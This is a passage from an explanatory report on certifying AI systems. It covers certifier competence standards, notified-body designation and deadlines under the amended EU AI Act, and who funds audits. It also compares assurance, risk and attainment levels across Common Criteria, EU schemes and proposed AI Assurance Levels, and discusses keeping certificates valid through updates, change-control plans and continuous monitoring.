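ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A general auditor can confirm that the screening company ran the bias test its policy requires, but an auditor needs some knowledge of AI to recognise that 50 applicants were far too few for that test. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to ensure that certifiers have this knowledge. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 began before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, so buyers with an early certificate may want to ask how the certifier showed its competence in AI. Meeting ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a certifier can audit the company's processes, but not that it can test the screening software.

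The European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies working under Annex VII. These bodies have to assess technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system, and assessing the documentation is product certification work. In the lobby version, a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could establish whether the company follows its testing procedure, but it would not have shown that it can judge the share of banned visitors the cameras miss.

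The recommendation is not binding, and when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor the member states had prescribed a standard for Annex VII work. When makers of some products, such as radio equipment, choose full quality assurance, the association instead recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 together with proof of product knowledge, a combination Jacobs and colleagues consider adequate. Their judgment may be too generous where AI is involved, because someone who knows radio equipment well may know very little about machine learning.

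### Designation under the amended AI Act

Even an accredited certifier can't issue certificates under the AI Act until a member state has designated it as a notified body. The certifier applies to the national notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors such bodies. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Article 30 gives them two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it has proved its competence in another way.

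In 2026, the European Union added a list of codes that describe what each body may assess. They are in the new Annex XIV:

| Type of code | Number | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | The product law that covers the system, such as the law on medical devices |
| AIB | 3 | The biometric use: remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition |
| AIH | 8 | The technology, such as systems that process text, systems that process images and video, or generative AI |

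A notified body for the lobby version would need two codes, one for remote biometric identification and one for images and video. A body that had examined only voice recognition might hold only the first. Machinery has no code, because the same amendment moved most of the rules for AI in machines into machinery law.

The technology codes are broad, and some will be hard to apply. Agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers, but many agents run on general-purpose models, which have a separate code. The maker of such an agent might have to find a body with both codes. The Commission can amend the list of codes as technology changes.

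The amendment is also meant to spare certifiers duplicate work. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can go through a single application and assessment, but only if the product law provides for this. A body already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

BSI (2026), a notified body, pointed out in a position paper on the proposal that some product laws, including the one on medical devices, don't provide for a single application. The legislators kept the condition, so the shortcut may be of little use for medical devices until that law changes. BSI also doubted that old documents would help much, because they don't cover new tasks such as testing datasets for bias.

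BSI wanted the authorities to treat designation under the AI Act as an extension of an existing designation and examine only the new competences. This would suit BSI commercially, but it is also sensible, because a body that has already shown its independence and sound management under medical device law gains little from showing them again. The authority could spend the time checking whether the body's staff understand machine learning.

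### The deadline of 28 January 2028

Under a transitional arrangement, notified bodies under the law for a product such as a medical device may also assess high-risk AI inside that product, provided an authority has already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but need not have obtained it by then.

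The preamble to the EU regulation says this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself gives no end date. If the power does lapse in January 2028, a body that applied on the last day would have about six months to obtain its designation before the rules for AI in these products apply on 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, bodies can still apply after the 18 months.

BSI raised the more basic objection that authorities had checked whether a medical device body's staff were competent to assess medical devices, and that many of those checks took place before the AI Act existed. A body could therefore meet the condition without having anyone who can evaluate a model. BSI also argued that the fixed deadline could push bodies to rush their applications before they had built up expertise, but the legislators kept the deadline.

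None of this helps the maker of the lobby version, because its software is a stand-alone biometric system and no product law exists under which a body could already be designated to assess it. The maker needs a body with the right AI Act codes, and enough time for the examination, before the rules apply on 2 December 2027.

### The certifiers' warnings about delay

The Commission must publish a list of the designated bodies and the activities each may carry out. Team-NB, the European association of bodies that assess medical devices, said that designation procedures could start only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, which might happen in early 2027 if legislators acted swiftly. That would leave less than two years for the authorities to designate bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. If biometric designations follow the same timetable, the authorities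 and the makers of systems like the lobby version will have less than a year.

Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of the period and different practices in different countries. The lack of harmonised standards also makes assessments more complex. BSI warned that postponing the rules could slow preparations, because certifiers hesitate to hire AI specialists when they don't know when demand will come. The legislators partly addressed this concern by setting fixed dates instead of dates that depend on the standards.

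Both organisations speak for businesses that would benefit from easier designation, but the calculation behind their warning does not depend on that. A shortage would also change the incentives. With only two or three bodies to choose from, a provider is less likely to find a lenient one, and a body with plenty of other work has less to lose by refusing a provider. But a body with a long queue may rush its examinations, and random assignment has little effect if only one body has the right codes.

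### Alternatives to payment by the applicant

AI assessors currently get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess, according to Brundage and colleagues. The researchers fear that competition for these companies' contracts will lead auditors to give approval without proper scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list several other possible funding sources, each with drawbacks, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work.

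**Insurers.** A company that insures an AI developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention, though two of them work for AIUC, which sells such insurance. But an insurer's concern is with losses it might have to cover. It pays nothing if screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant who never finds out. It also doesn't pay for losses above the policy's limit, which matters most for the rare disasters people fear from the most capable models. An insurer may also overlook a weak audit to win a large customer.

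**A pool run by a regulator** is the closest option to the arrangement in Gujarat, and the other one Brundage and colleagues single out. Companies would pay into the pool, and the regulator would choose and pay the auditors. The regulator would need legal authority to collect the money, and a government that wanted to please the industry could cut its budget. Setting the fee would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the plants were fairly similar. A flat fee that covers an examination of the door version might pay for only a fraction of the work on a general-purpose model. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether companies would accept the fee, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

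Business customers, such as banks or hospitals, could pay for audits of the AI systems they use, which would give the auditor a reason to look for the faults that matter to those customers. But each customer would prefer to read a report that another customer had paid for. If the report stays confidential, several customers may pay for the same work. Customers also can't make the developer open its records unless they are important enough to the developer to insist on it in the contract.

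Brundage and colleagues suggest that even a small levy on all developers could fund many more audits. An industry body or an independent organisation would manage the money. If the largest developers dominate the industry body, they will still influence their auditors, though less directly. Smaller firms may also object to paying to examine models far more dangerous than their own.

These methods can be combined. In a voluntary scheme, the simplest change would be for the applicant to keep paying but no longer choose its certifier. The applicant would pay a published fee to the scheme owner, which would pick a competent certifier at random and use part of the money for re-checks. This needs no new law or source of funds, but it does require enough qualified certifiers and a scheme owner that does not depend on having as many certificate holders as possible. Duflo and colleagues tested a larger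 set of changes, so this one may not produce the same results.

Even if someone else paid them, auditors of the most capable models would still depend on developers for access. Developers currently grant it voluntarily, and an auditor who publishes a harsh finding may not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To avoid the weakness of ordinary accreditation, it should have the access and money to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

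## Certification levels and what they measure

Many schemes award a level along with the certificate, but the same level name can mean different things. If the lobby version of the face-matching software were labelled "high", a reader could take that to mean how dangerous the use is, how thorough the examination was, or how good the result was.

A risk level describes how much harm a use could do. The AI Act's classes, which run from minimal-risk to prohibited uses, are risk levels. The lobby version belongs in a higher class than the door version, regardless of its accuracy.

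An assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluator examined a system. For software that identifies banned visitors, reading the company's test reports gives less assurance than filming 300 volunteers as they walk through a real lobby. A more thorough evaluation does not improve the software, and may show that it misses 6% of banned visitors instead of the 2% the company reported.

A level of attainment describes how well the applicant did. For example, a scheme could give gold to software that misses 2% of cases and bronze to software that misses 6%.

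The risk of a use, the depth of the examination and the score are related, since a more dangerous use justifies a closer examination and often a stricter pass mark. But one can't be inferred from another. A system with a high-risk use could get an excellent score from a superficial examination, which would give a buyer more reason to worry than a mediocre score from a thorough one.

### Common Criteria

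The best-known assurance levels in computing are those of Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, an accredited laboratory examines the product, a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate.

Common Criteria (2022), the standard's list of requirement packages, sets out seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), meant to balance assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. The last column below shows where each EAL would fall under the EU scheme based on Common Criteria if the vendor adds no extra checks.

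| Level | What evaluators examine | Attackers the product must resist | EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Specification and user guidance, with independent tests | None specified; evaluators search for publicly known weaknesses | Substantial |
| EAL2 | Also a basic design and the developer's own tests | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL3 | Also fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic | Substantial |
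| EAL4 | Also a more detailed design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic | High |
| EAL5 | Also the whole implementation and a semi-formal design | Moderate | High |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | Also a formal, mathematical model of the security rules | High | High |

Evaluators can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. From EAL2 up, the developer has to provide design information and test results. EAL4 is the highest level likely to make economic sense for an existing product line. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated University of Texas at Austin lecture, puts an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. A vendor may add checks to a level but can't claim the level if any of its required checks are left out, so extra work in one area can't make up for a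 gap in another.

A product's security claims are in a separate document, the security target, which the applicant may write itself. The EAL does not show how extensive those claims are. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of the public archive of certificates, gives the example of a network camera whose evaluation treated the network interface as always trusted. Probably nobody tested that interface, although an attacker would very likely start there. The study reports anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the scope of the evaluation on purpose because this is easier than fixing the product.

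The same researchers checked whether products at higher levels had fewer or milder flaws. They matched certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The correlation between a product's EAL and the average severity of its flaws was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have somewhat milder flaws. They found no such relation between the EAL and the number of flaws.

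The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Developers who pay for EAL5 may already be more careful, and the highest levels cover different kinds of products from the lowest. The database is also incomplete, and the researchers counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluators were not asked to examine.

Products certified at high assurance levels have also had serious flaws. *SoK* lists three critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in such products: ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva. *sec-certs* recounts that, in the Minerva case, a certified smart card relied on a certified cryptographic library that offered both secure and fast functions. The fast functions had no protection against attackers who infer secret keys from a chip's power use, and the card probably used them by mistake. The fault lay in how the developers had combined the card and the library.

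### The EU's basic, substantial and high

The European Union's Cybersecurity Act sets three assurance levels that certification schemes for digital products and services can use. The level must match the risk of the intended use, judged by how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. Riskier uses therefore require a more thorough evaluation.

At the basic level, evaluators at least review the technical documentation. At the substantial level, they check the product for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether its security functions work, assuming attackers with limited skill and resources. At the high level, they also attack the product, which is called penetration testing, to see whether it withstands skilled and well-resourced attackers. Where these activities do not fit, evaluators may substitute equivalent ones.

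A scheme may let manufacturers assess themselves, but only at the basic level. The manufacturer then issues an "EU statement of conformity" rather than a certificate, which only an outside body can issue. A buyer who sees "basic" therefore has to check whether it comes from a statement or a certificate. At the high level, a national authority must issue the certificate itself, approve it individually, or delegate the task to a certification body.

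The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) applies these levels to Common Criteria. It omits the "basic" level and forbids self-assessment. It bases the level on one component of the EAL, the depth of the vulnerability analysis, rather than the whole EAL. This component is graded from 1 to 5, with grades 1 and 2 counting as "substantial" and 3 to 5 as "high". The label must show the grade next to the level, which is useful because "high" covers resistance to attackers ranging from fairly modest to very capable.

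Grades 4 and 5 are normally open only to product types that have an agreed evaluation method. AI schemes would benefit from the same rule. Without an agreed way to attack an AI agent, for instance, two laboratories could both promise "high" assurance but do very different work.

The levels may change. On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the whole Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*). *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, mentions rules on issuing certificates, including those at the "high" level.

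### AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The readiness column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness | Errors and deception it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
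| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to provoke misbehaviour | Achievable, with early pilots done | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in sampled areas |
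| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all computers; short-notice inspections | Checking the hardware itself; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

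The estimates for the upper two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

A higher AAL means that the auditor is more confident in its conclusions, not that the company performed better. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

The main division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss fraud. At AAL-1 they largely accept the company's statements, and by the standards of some other fields this would not count as an audit. An AAL-1 review can still correct the abstraction error of judging a product by its bare model. At AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and can rule out some kinds of configuration drift. But they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they might not discover an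 entire model that the developer had hidden.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is open to examination. Brundage and colleagues still think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on it when the stakes are very high, because a company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with others. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, is meant for that outsider. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Even at AAL-4, a wholly new method of evasion could succeed.

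They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

One drawback of the scale is that it combines an audit's depth with its scope. These are separate in Common Criteria, where the security target sets the scope and the EAL sets the depth. If auditors spent a year with full access to one chatbot and saw nothing else of the company, no AAL would describe their work well, because it would be far deeper than AAL-1 and much too narrow for AAL-3. The scale also includes independence, since someone other than the audited company must fund an AAL-3 audit. An audit report should therefore give the scope and the funding source as well as the level.

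### Schemes that grade the applicant

AgentCertified, a small private scheme for AI agents, publishes five tiers: Pre Assessment, In Progress, Certified, Advanced and Elite. An agent moves up by raising its weighted score across seven dimensions, and the scheme also sets minimums for the individual dimensions. AgentCertified's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* gives a weight of 16 to governance, which includes board oversight and written policies, and 14 to the "autonomy envelope", the boundary between what the agent may do alone and what a human must confirm. The lower weight for the autonomy envelope is odd, because AgentCertified calls it the most important constraint on operational risk.

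Pre Assessment, the lowest tier in AgentCertified's *Certification levels*, involves less than a self-assessment. An operator needs only an agent in use or on trial, and enters the tier by opening an evidence file. The operator then receives a written report on what is missing, and the status lapses after three months unless the operator progresses. AgentCertified states that Pre Assessment is not a certification and that insurers typically treat operators at this tier as uncertified, but a customer who sees the tier on an operator's website may not read those conditions. A scheme owner could avoid this problem by calling the stage an application and leaving it out of the list of levels.

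Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, gives companies tags called conscious, adoptive, committed, reliable and pioneer. MediaOne's *Saudi Arabia's SDAIA announces issuance of accreditation certificate to AI service providers* reports that the tags follow "the risk levels involved" and also that they reflect the maturity of a company's ethical practices. The names suggest a scale of maturity, but the first description could be taken to mean that pioneer companies run the riskiest systems.

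It is also unclear how much outside checking the Saudi tags involve. Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia* reports that companies go through assessment on a government platform, but LegalCommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* describes self-assessment tools, optional registration and badges, with organisations mainly responsible for their own compliance. A company considering the scheme should ask SDAIA which tags, if any, require someone else to verify its answers.

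*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with more carefully specified levels, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype divides an AI system's life into five stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. The stages contain 41 topics, and the assessor rates each one from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry leading), once for the team's process and once for the outcome. For example, a team that has given no thought to monitoring gets a 1 for process. A team gets a 2 if its monitoring plan leaves out something critical, such as whether the data will remain available, and a 3 if the plan covers everything critical. A 4 also requires plans for regular interviews with users and the people the system affects.

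Each stage's assurance rating depends on its lowest topic rating. If the lowest topic rating is 1, the stage gets a 2, and if it is 2, the stage gets a 3. A stage gets the top rating of 4 only if no topic is rated below 3. The system as a whole receives the rating of its worst stage, so a team can raise that rating only by improving the lowest-rated topics.

Kim and colleagues reserve the lowest assurance rating, 1, for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. The scale therefore measures two different things, because a 1 describes the examination and the ratings from 2 to 4 describe the system. A company that had an excellent product but withheld access would rank below one that gave access and failed. This makes some sense because it removes the reward for hiding a failure, but "not assessed" would be a clearer label than the lowest number.

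The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They regard the results as early evidence that the method is usable, but do not claim that better-rated systems do less harm.

### How an average can hide a serious weakness

Adding up points creates a problem that the weakest-point rule avoids. Suppose two makers of job-screening software apply to a scheme that scores three dimensions out of 100.

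| Product | Accuracy | Security | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

If silver requires a score of at least 70, A gets it and B does not, even though A treats some groups of applicants very badly and its good security does not help the people it wrongly rejects.

More dimensions make this worse. A shortfall in one dimension lowers the total by the size of the shortfall times the dimension's weight. A's fairness score is 60 points below its other scores, which lowers its total by 20 points when fairness counts for a third. If fairness counted for 14% and the product scored 90 on everything else, the same shortfall would lower the total by only 8.4 points, to 81.6.

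A minimum score for each dimension solves most of the problem. If every score has to reach 50, A gets no level until its bias score does. Citcom's *AI assessment*, which describes planned badges for AI products, reports early discussions of minimum thresholds that would vary by dimension and type of product. Varying the thresholds seems right, because a score of 50 for ease of use may be tolerable where a score of 50 for safety is not.

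Kim and colleagues let the lowest score decide the overall rating, which can penalize good systems when there are many scores. Their method can produce 82 ratings. If each had a 1% chance of being the lowest grade, independently of the others, about 56% of systems would get at least one (1 − 0.99^82), and all of these would receive an overall rating of 2 or lower. A good system whose team had kept no accessible records of its work in one stage could get the same overall rating as a system that had failed almost everywhere. Kim and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting all the separate ratings.

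A scheme can also publish a profile without an overall grade. The label described in the OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, each with its own criteria. An employer comparing A and B could then see the 30. The disadvantage is that a busy buyer may want one answer and will perhaps average the five scores anyway.

### Why certifiers may prefer coarse grades

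A certifier that scores a product 73 out of 100 often publishes only "certified" or "silver". Economists have offered several explanations for this, each based on a simplified model.

Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* considers a certifier that has no competitors, tests honestly and wants to earn as much as possible. Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly from €0 to €100, and only sellers know what their own products are worth. If every seller buys a certificate that confirms only that the certifier examined the product, buyers pay the average value, €50. Buyers would assume that a seller without a certificate had a worthless product, so the certifier can charge nearly €50 and keep every customer.

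If the certifier published exact values, sellers of poor products would have no reason to pay. The certifier would earn the most by charging €25, and only sellers with products in the better half would apply. The rest would sell uncertified for €25, the average value of products in the lower half. The certifier's income per seller in the market would fall from nearly €50 to €12.50.

The result depends heavily on the monopoly and on buyers assuming the worst about sellers without a certificate. Lizzeri showed that competition can push certifiers to reveal everything. Sellers in his model also cannot improve their products. In AI, several schemes compete and most products have no certificate, so lacking one does not yet look suspicious. The model describes a risk in a future market with one dominant scheme better than it describes today's market.

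Coarse grades can also serve the public. In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen assumed a certifier that wants buyers to learn as much as possible, and sellers who apply only if it pays. Suppose that in the same market an application costs the seller €20 in fees and staff time. If the certifier publishes exact values, nobody with a product worth less than €40 applies. A seller with a €40 product would keep €20 after costs, which is also the average price of the uncertified products, worth between €0 and €40. Buyers can't tell a €35 product from a €5 one because neither is certified.

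Now suppose the certifier gives every product worth between €20 and €40 the same grade, "basic", and still publishes exact values above that. A basic product sells for €30, which leaves the seller €10 after the €20 fee. An uncertified product now also sells for €10, so the seller gains nothing by applying. If the fee were slightly lower, all these sellers would apply. Buyers would know as much as before about the better products and could also tell the worst from the mediocre. This only works if buyers understand what "basic" covers, because they will overpay if they take it for a mark of quality.

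Sellers may also avoid certification because they fear rejection. Emmanuel Farhi, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied this in *Fear of Rejection?* (2013). In their model, sellers want a chance at a high grade, but buyers think less of a product if they learn it was rejected, and a rejected seller loses time applying to a less demanding certifier. Tiers reduce both problems because a seller that misses the top grade immediately gets a lower one.

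The model assumes that sellers are impatient and that buyers may find out about failed applications. Both assumptions are plausible for AI, where products age quickly. Under the AI Act, a notified body must tell other notified bodies about refusals and cannot offer a lower grade. A voluntary scheme could give the door version bronze, where a pass-or-fail scheme would refuse to certify it. But if every applicant gets some tier, buyers will eventually treat the lowest one as a rejection.

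### Levels compared with pass or fail

In these models, offering levels leads more companies to apply and gives those that pass easily a reason to keep improving. Under a pass-or-fail scheme with a 5% limit on misses, the maker of the lobby version gains nothing from reducing its misses from 4% to 2%.

Levels also create more thresholds, and companies tend to do just enough to cross them. If gold starts at 80, a company at 78 will look for the two easiest points, which may come from tidier documents rather than fewer false alerts. Once it reaches 81, it can stop improving and still keep gold. A pass-or-fail scheme has the same weakness, but with only one threshold, fewer companies are close enough to be influenced by it. Scheme owners can reduce the problem by giving points mainly for measured results, which are harder to improve than paperwork.

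The more serious problem is that buyers misread the levels. In Common Criteria, some assume that EAL 4 is better than EAL 2, according to *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, a blog post by the consultancy Corsec. Corsec points out that a product with a higher EAL is not necessarily more secure, because the level only shows that a laboratory has seen more evidence that the product does what its maker claims. Vendors nevertheless competed for higher levels, which made evaluations slower and more expensive.

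NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* (EAL) notes that the American scheme has since switched from graded levels to protection profiles, which set common requirements for a whole category of product. If a product claims exact conformance to a profile, its vendor can't add checks to obtain a higher EAL. Buyers lose some information about the most thoroughly examined products, but they can compare two firewalls without wondering whether one maker promised less.

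AI schemes are far from having common requirements of this kind. An early draft of ISO/IEC 42007 let each scheme owner choose which properties to examine, so a gold rating for accuracy and security in one scheme can't be compared with a gold rating for fairness and privacy in another.

Pass or fail is better for legal requirements, because a system that fails a safety requirement should not go on sale with a bronze certificate. In voluntary schemes, two or three levels of attainment are probably worth the extra complexity if each level has minimums for the dimensions where failure does serious harm. The certificate should show the assurance level separately. For the lobby version, a buyer would learn much more from "silver, based on the evaluators' own tests in three lobbies" than from "silver", and would be unlikely to confuse it with "silver, based on documents supplied by the company".

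## Keeping, changing and losing a certificate

The maker of an AI system may release an update every week, and every customer could be running it by the next morning. A year after certification, the software in use could be 52 versions newer than the one the evaluators examined. By contrast, a certifier that approves a boiler examines one unit, and the factory then builds thousands more to the same drawings. Those boilers wear out, but their design doesn't change overnight.

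Performance can also change when nobody touches the software, for instance when winter comes and visitors start wearing hats.

In the June 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007, the clause on patches and updates contained only a note saying the drafters were "not sure how to tackle this". The draft suggested that how far a holder could patch a system before it needed another examination was a matter of degree. It also asked whether a certificate could stay valid indefinitely unless the system got worse, as when a certifier approves a type of product, but noted that an AI system may be both the type and its only copy. A company that updates its software in place may not have kept the approved version, so an inspector may be unable to compare the two as they would compare a boiler with its approved type.

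A scheme owner can require a new examination after each important change, approve a range of changes in advance, monitor the system continuously, or issue certificates that expire quickly.

### Re-examination after a substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. The rule applies even if only existing customers receive the change.

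Using the cameras to find lost children would count as a significant change because it changes the system's purpose, but giving the guards' alert button a new colour would not. A new matching model is harder to classify. The company may think it is more accurate, but a model that misses fewer people overall can still miss more people in headscarves.

A provider with an Annex VII certificate must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. The provider still judges which changes could have such an effect, so the body may never hear of those the provider considers harmless. A provider under internal control, such as the maker of the screening software, makes all these judgements itself.

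Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when they accumulate. Suppose the lobby version misses 2% of banned visitors when it gets its certificate, and each weekly release adds 0.1 percentage points. No single release looks important, but after 30 weeks the software misses 5%. Providers should therefore compare each release with both the certified version and the previous release.

Annex VII sets no time limit for assessing a change, but medical device law gives some idea of how long it might take. From 25 February 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives notified bodies up to 30 days to review a planned change to a device, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to issue a supplement. That adds up to 140 days, in which a developer with weekly releases would put out 20. These periods also pause, up to five times before approval, while the body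 waits for answers from the manufacturer.

Such delays are dangerous if the change fixes a security flaw, and Annex VII has no fast track for urgent fixes. The owner of a voluntary scheme could let holders install an urgent fix at once and report it within a few days, provided they change nothing else.

### Approving changes in advance

Under the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must describe the planned changes to the system and its performance, as well as the technical measures that will keep it compliant, and include test reports on the changes.

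Software that engineers retrain and release every week does not learn by itself, so the exception may not cover it. However, the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so the result may be the same. It is less clear whether the provider must still report each planned change to the notified body. The provider and the body should settle this before the body issues the certificate.

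A plan for the lobby version might let the company retrain the matching model once a month on new footage from approved types of camera. Before each release, the company would test the new model on 1,000 walks not used in training. If the model missed more than 3% of people overall, or more than 5% of those in hats or headscarves, the company would keep the old one. The plan would not cover new types of camera or longer banned lists. If it allowed "improvements to accuracy" without such limits, it would cover almost any change.

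The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve these plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

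The FDA reviews the plan for changes before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, the plan gets outside review only if the system goes to a notified body. A provider that assesses its own system under internal control can write and approve the plan itself, which exempts it from repeating the assessment.

Advance approval works best for familiar changes, such as retraining on more data. It can't cover a technique that nobody had thought of when the certifier approved the plan. A long series of permitted changes can also produce a model very different from the original, so the plan needs an expiry date.

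### Continuous monitoring

In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. The method is meant to replace a traditional audit's one-time assessment with frequent automated checks.

The company first gathers the requirements that apply to its system, identifies the risks behind them, and turns each requirement into something a program can measure. For the lobby version, the risk might be that guards start ignoring alerts, so the company could measure the number of false alerts per day and set a limit of ten. The company records these choices in a machine-readable file that configures the checks. Software then collects evidence such as logs and model parameters, compares the measurements with the limits, and updates the system's conformity status. The checks run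 whenever the company deploys a new model and at set intervals, and can also run after events such as a marked shift in the input data.

A certification body can connect its own software to this evidence. ETSI calls the result a "living certificate", which the software could renew or revoke automatically. The provider would be liable for supplying intact evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly.

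Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification, describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first to allow continuous, automatic tracking of regulatory requirements for AI. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require this method, but expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment.

Some checks suit automation well. One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and might copy their names or email addresses into its summaries or logs. A program can search every summary for these details, while a visiting auditor could read only a small sample. A program can also record which version was running on a given day.

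Other failures leave no trace in the logs. The software can count the lobby version's false alerts if guards mark them as false, but when it fails to recognise a banned visitor, the log looks the same as if he had never come. To measure misses, somebody still has to send people with known identities past the cameras. Human oversight is also hard to quantify, because a guard who dismisses an alert in two seconds may be certain or may have stopped paying attention.

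People also have to decide what to measure. Under ETSI's method, the audited company defines the scope, leads the choice of measures and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices "where applicable". A certifier should therefore approve the limits and collect some of the evidence itself.

Automatic revocation is riskier than automatic measurement. A daily check with a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound system will fail it three or four times a year. The AI Act also requires notified bodies to act proportionately and give reasons before withdrawing a certificate. A failed check should therefore start an investigation, and a person should decide what happens to the certificate.

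### How long certificates last

Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for Annex III systems. The notified body can set a shorter period. The provider can ask for extensions, each of which has the same limit and requires a re-assessment. A supplement is valid only as long as the certificate it belongs to.

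Voluntary schemes usually check more often. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets a three-year cycle for management system certificates, including those under ISO/IEC 42001.

| Certificate | Full assessment or renewal | Checks in between | Weekly releases before renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, regulated products | Up to 5 years | Periodic audits, no set frequency | Up to 260 |
| AI Act, Annex III | Up to 4 years | Periodic audits, no set frequency | Up to 208 |
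| ISO/IEC 42001 | 3 years | Audits at least once a year | 156 |
| AIUC-1 | 1 year | Tests every quarter | 52 |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's processes, so 156 releases matter less to it than they would to a certificate for the software.

A short validity period limits how long a system can stay certified with an unnoticed fault. It also makes disputes about what counts as a substantial change less important, because the next examination comes soon anyway. But holders pay for repeated examinations even if little has changed, and certifiers may not have enough staff to carry them out. The new medical device rules allow up to 110 days for re-certification, not counting interruptions. If renewing an AI certificate took as long, the holder of a six-month certificate would have to apply again after about ten weeks.

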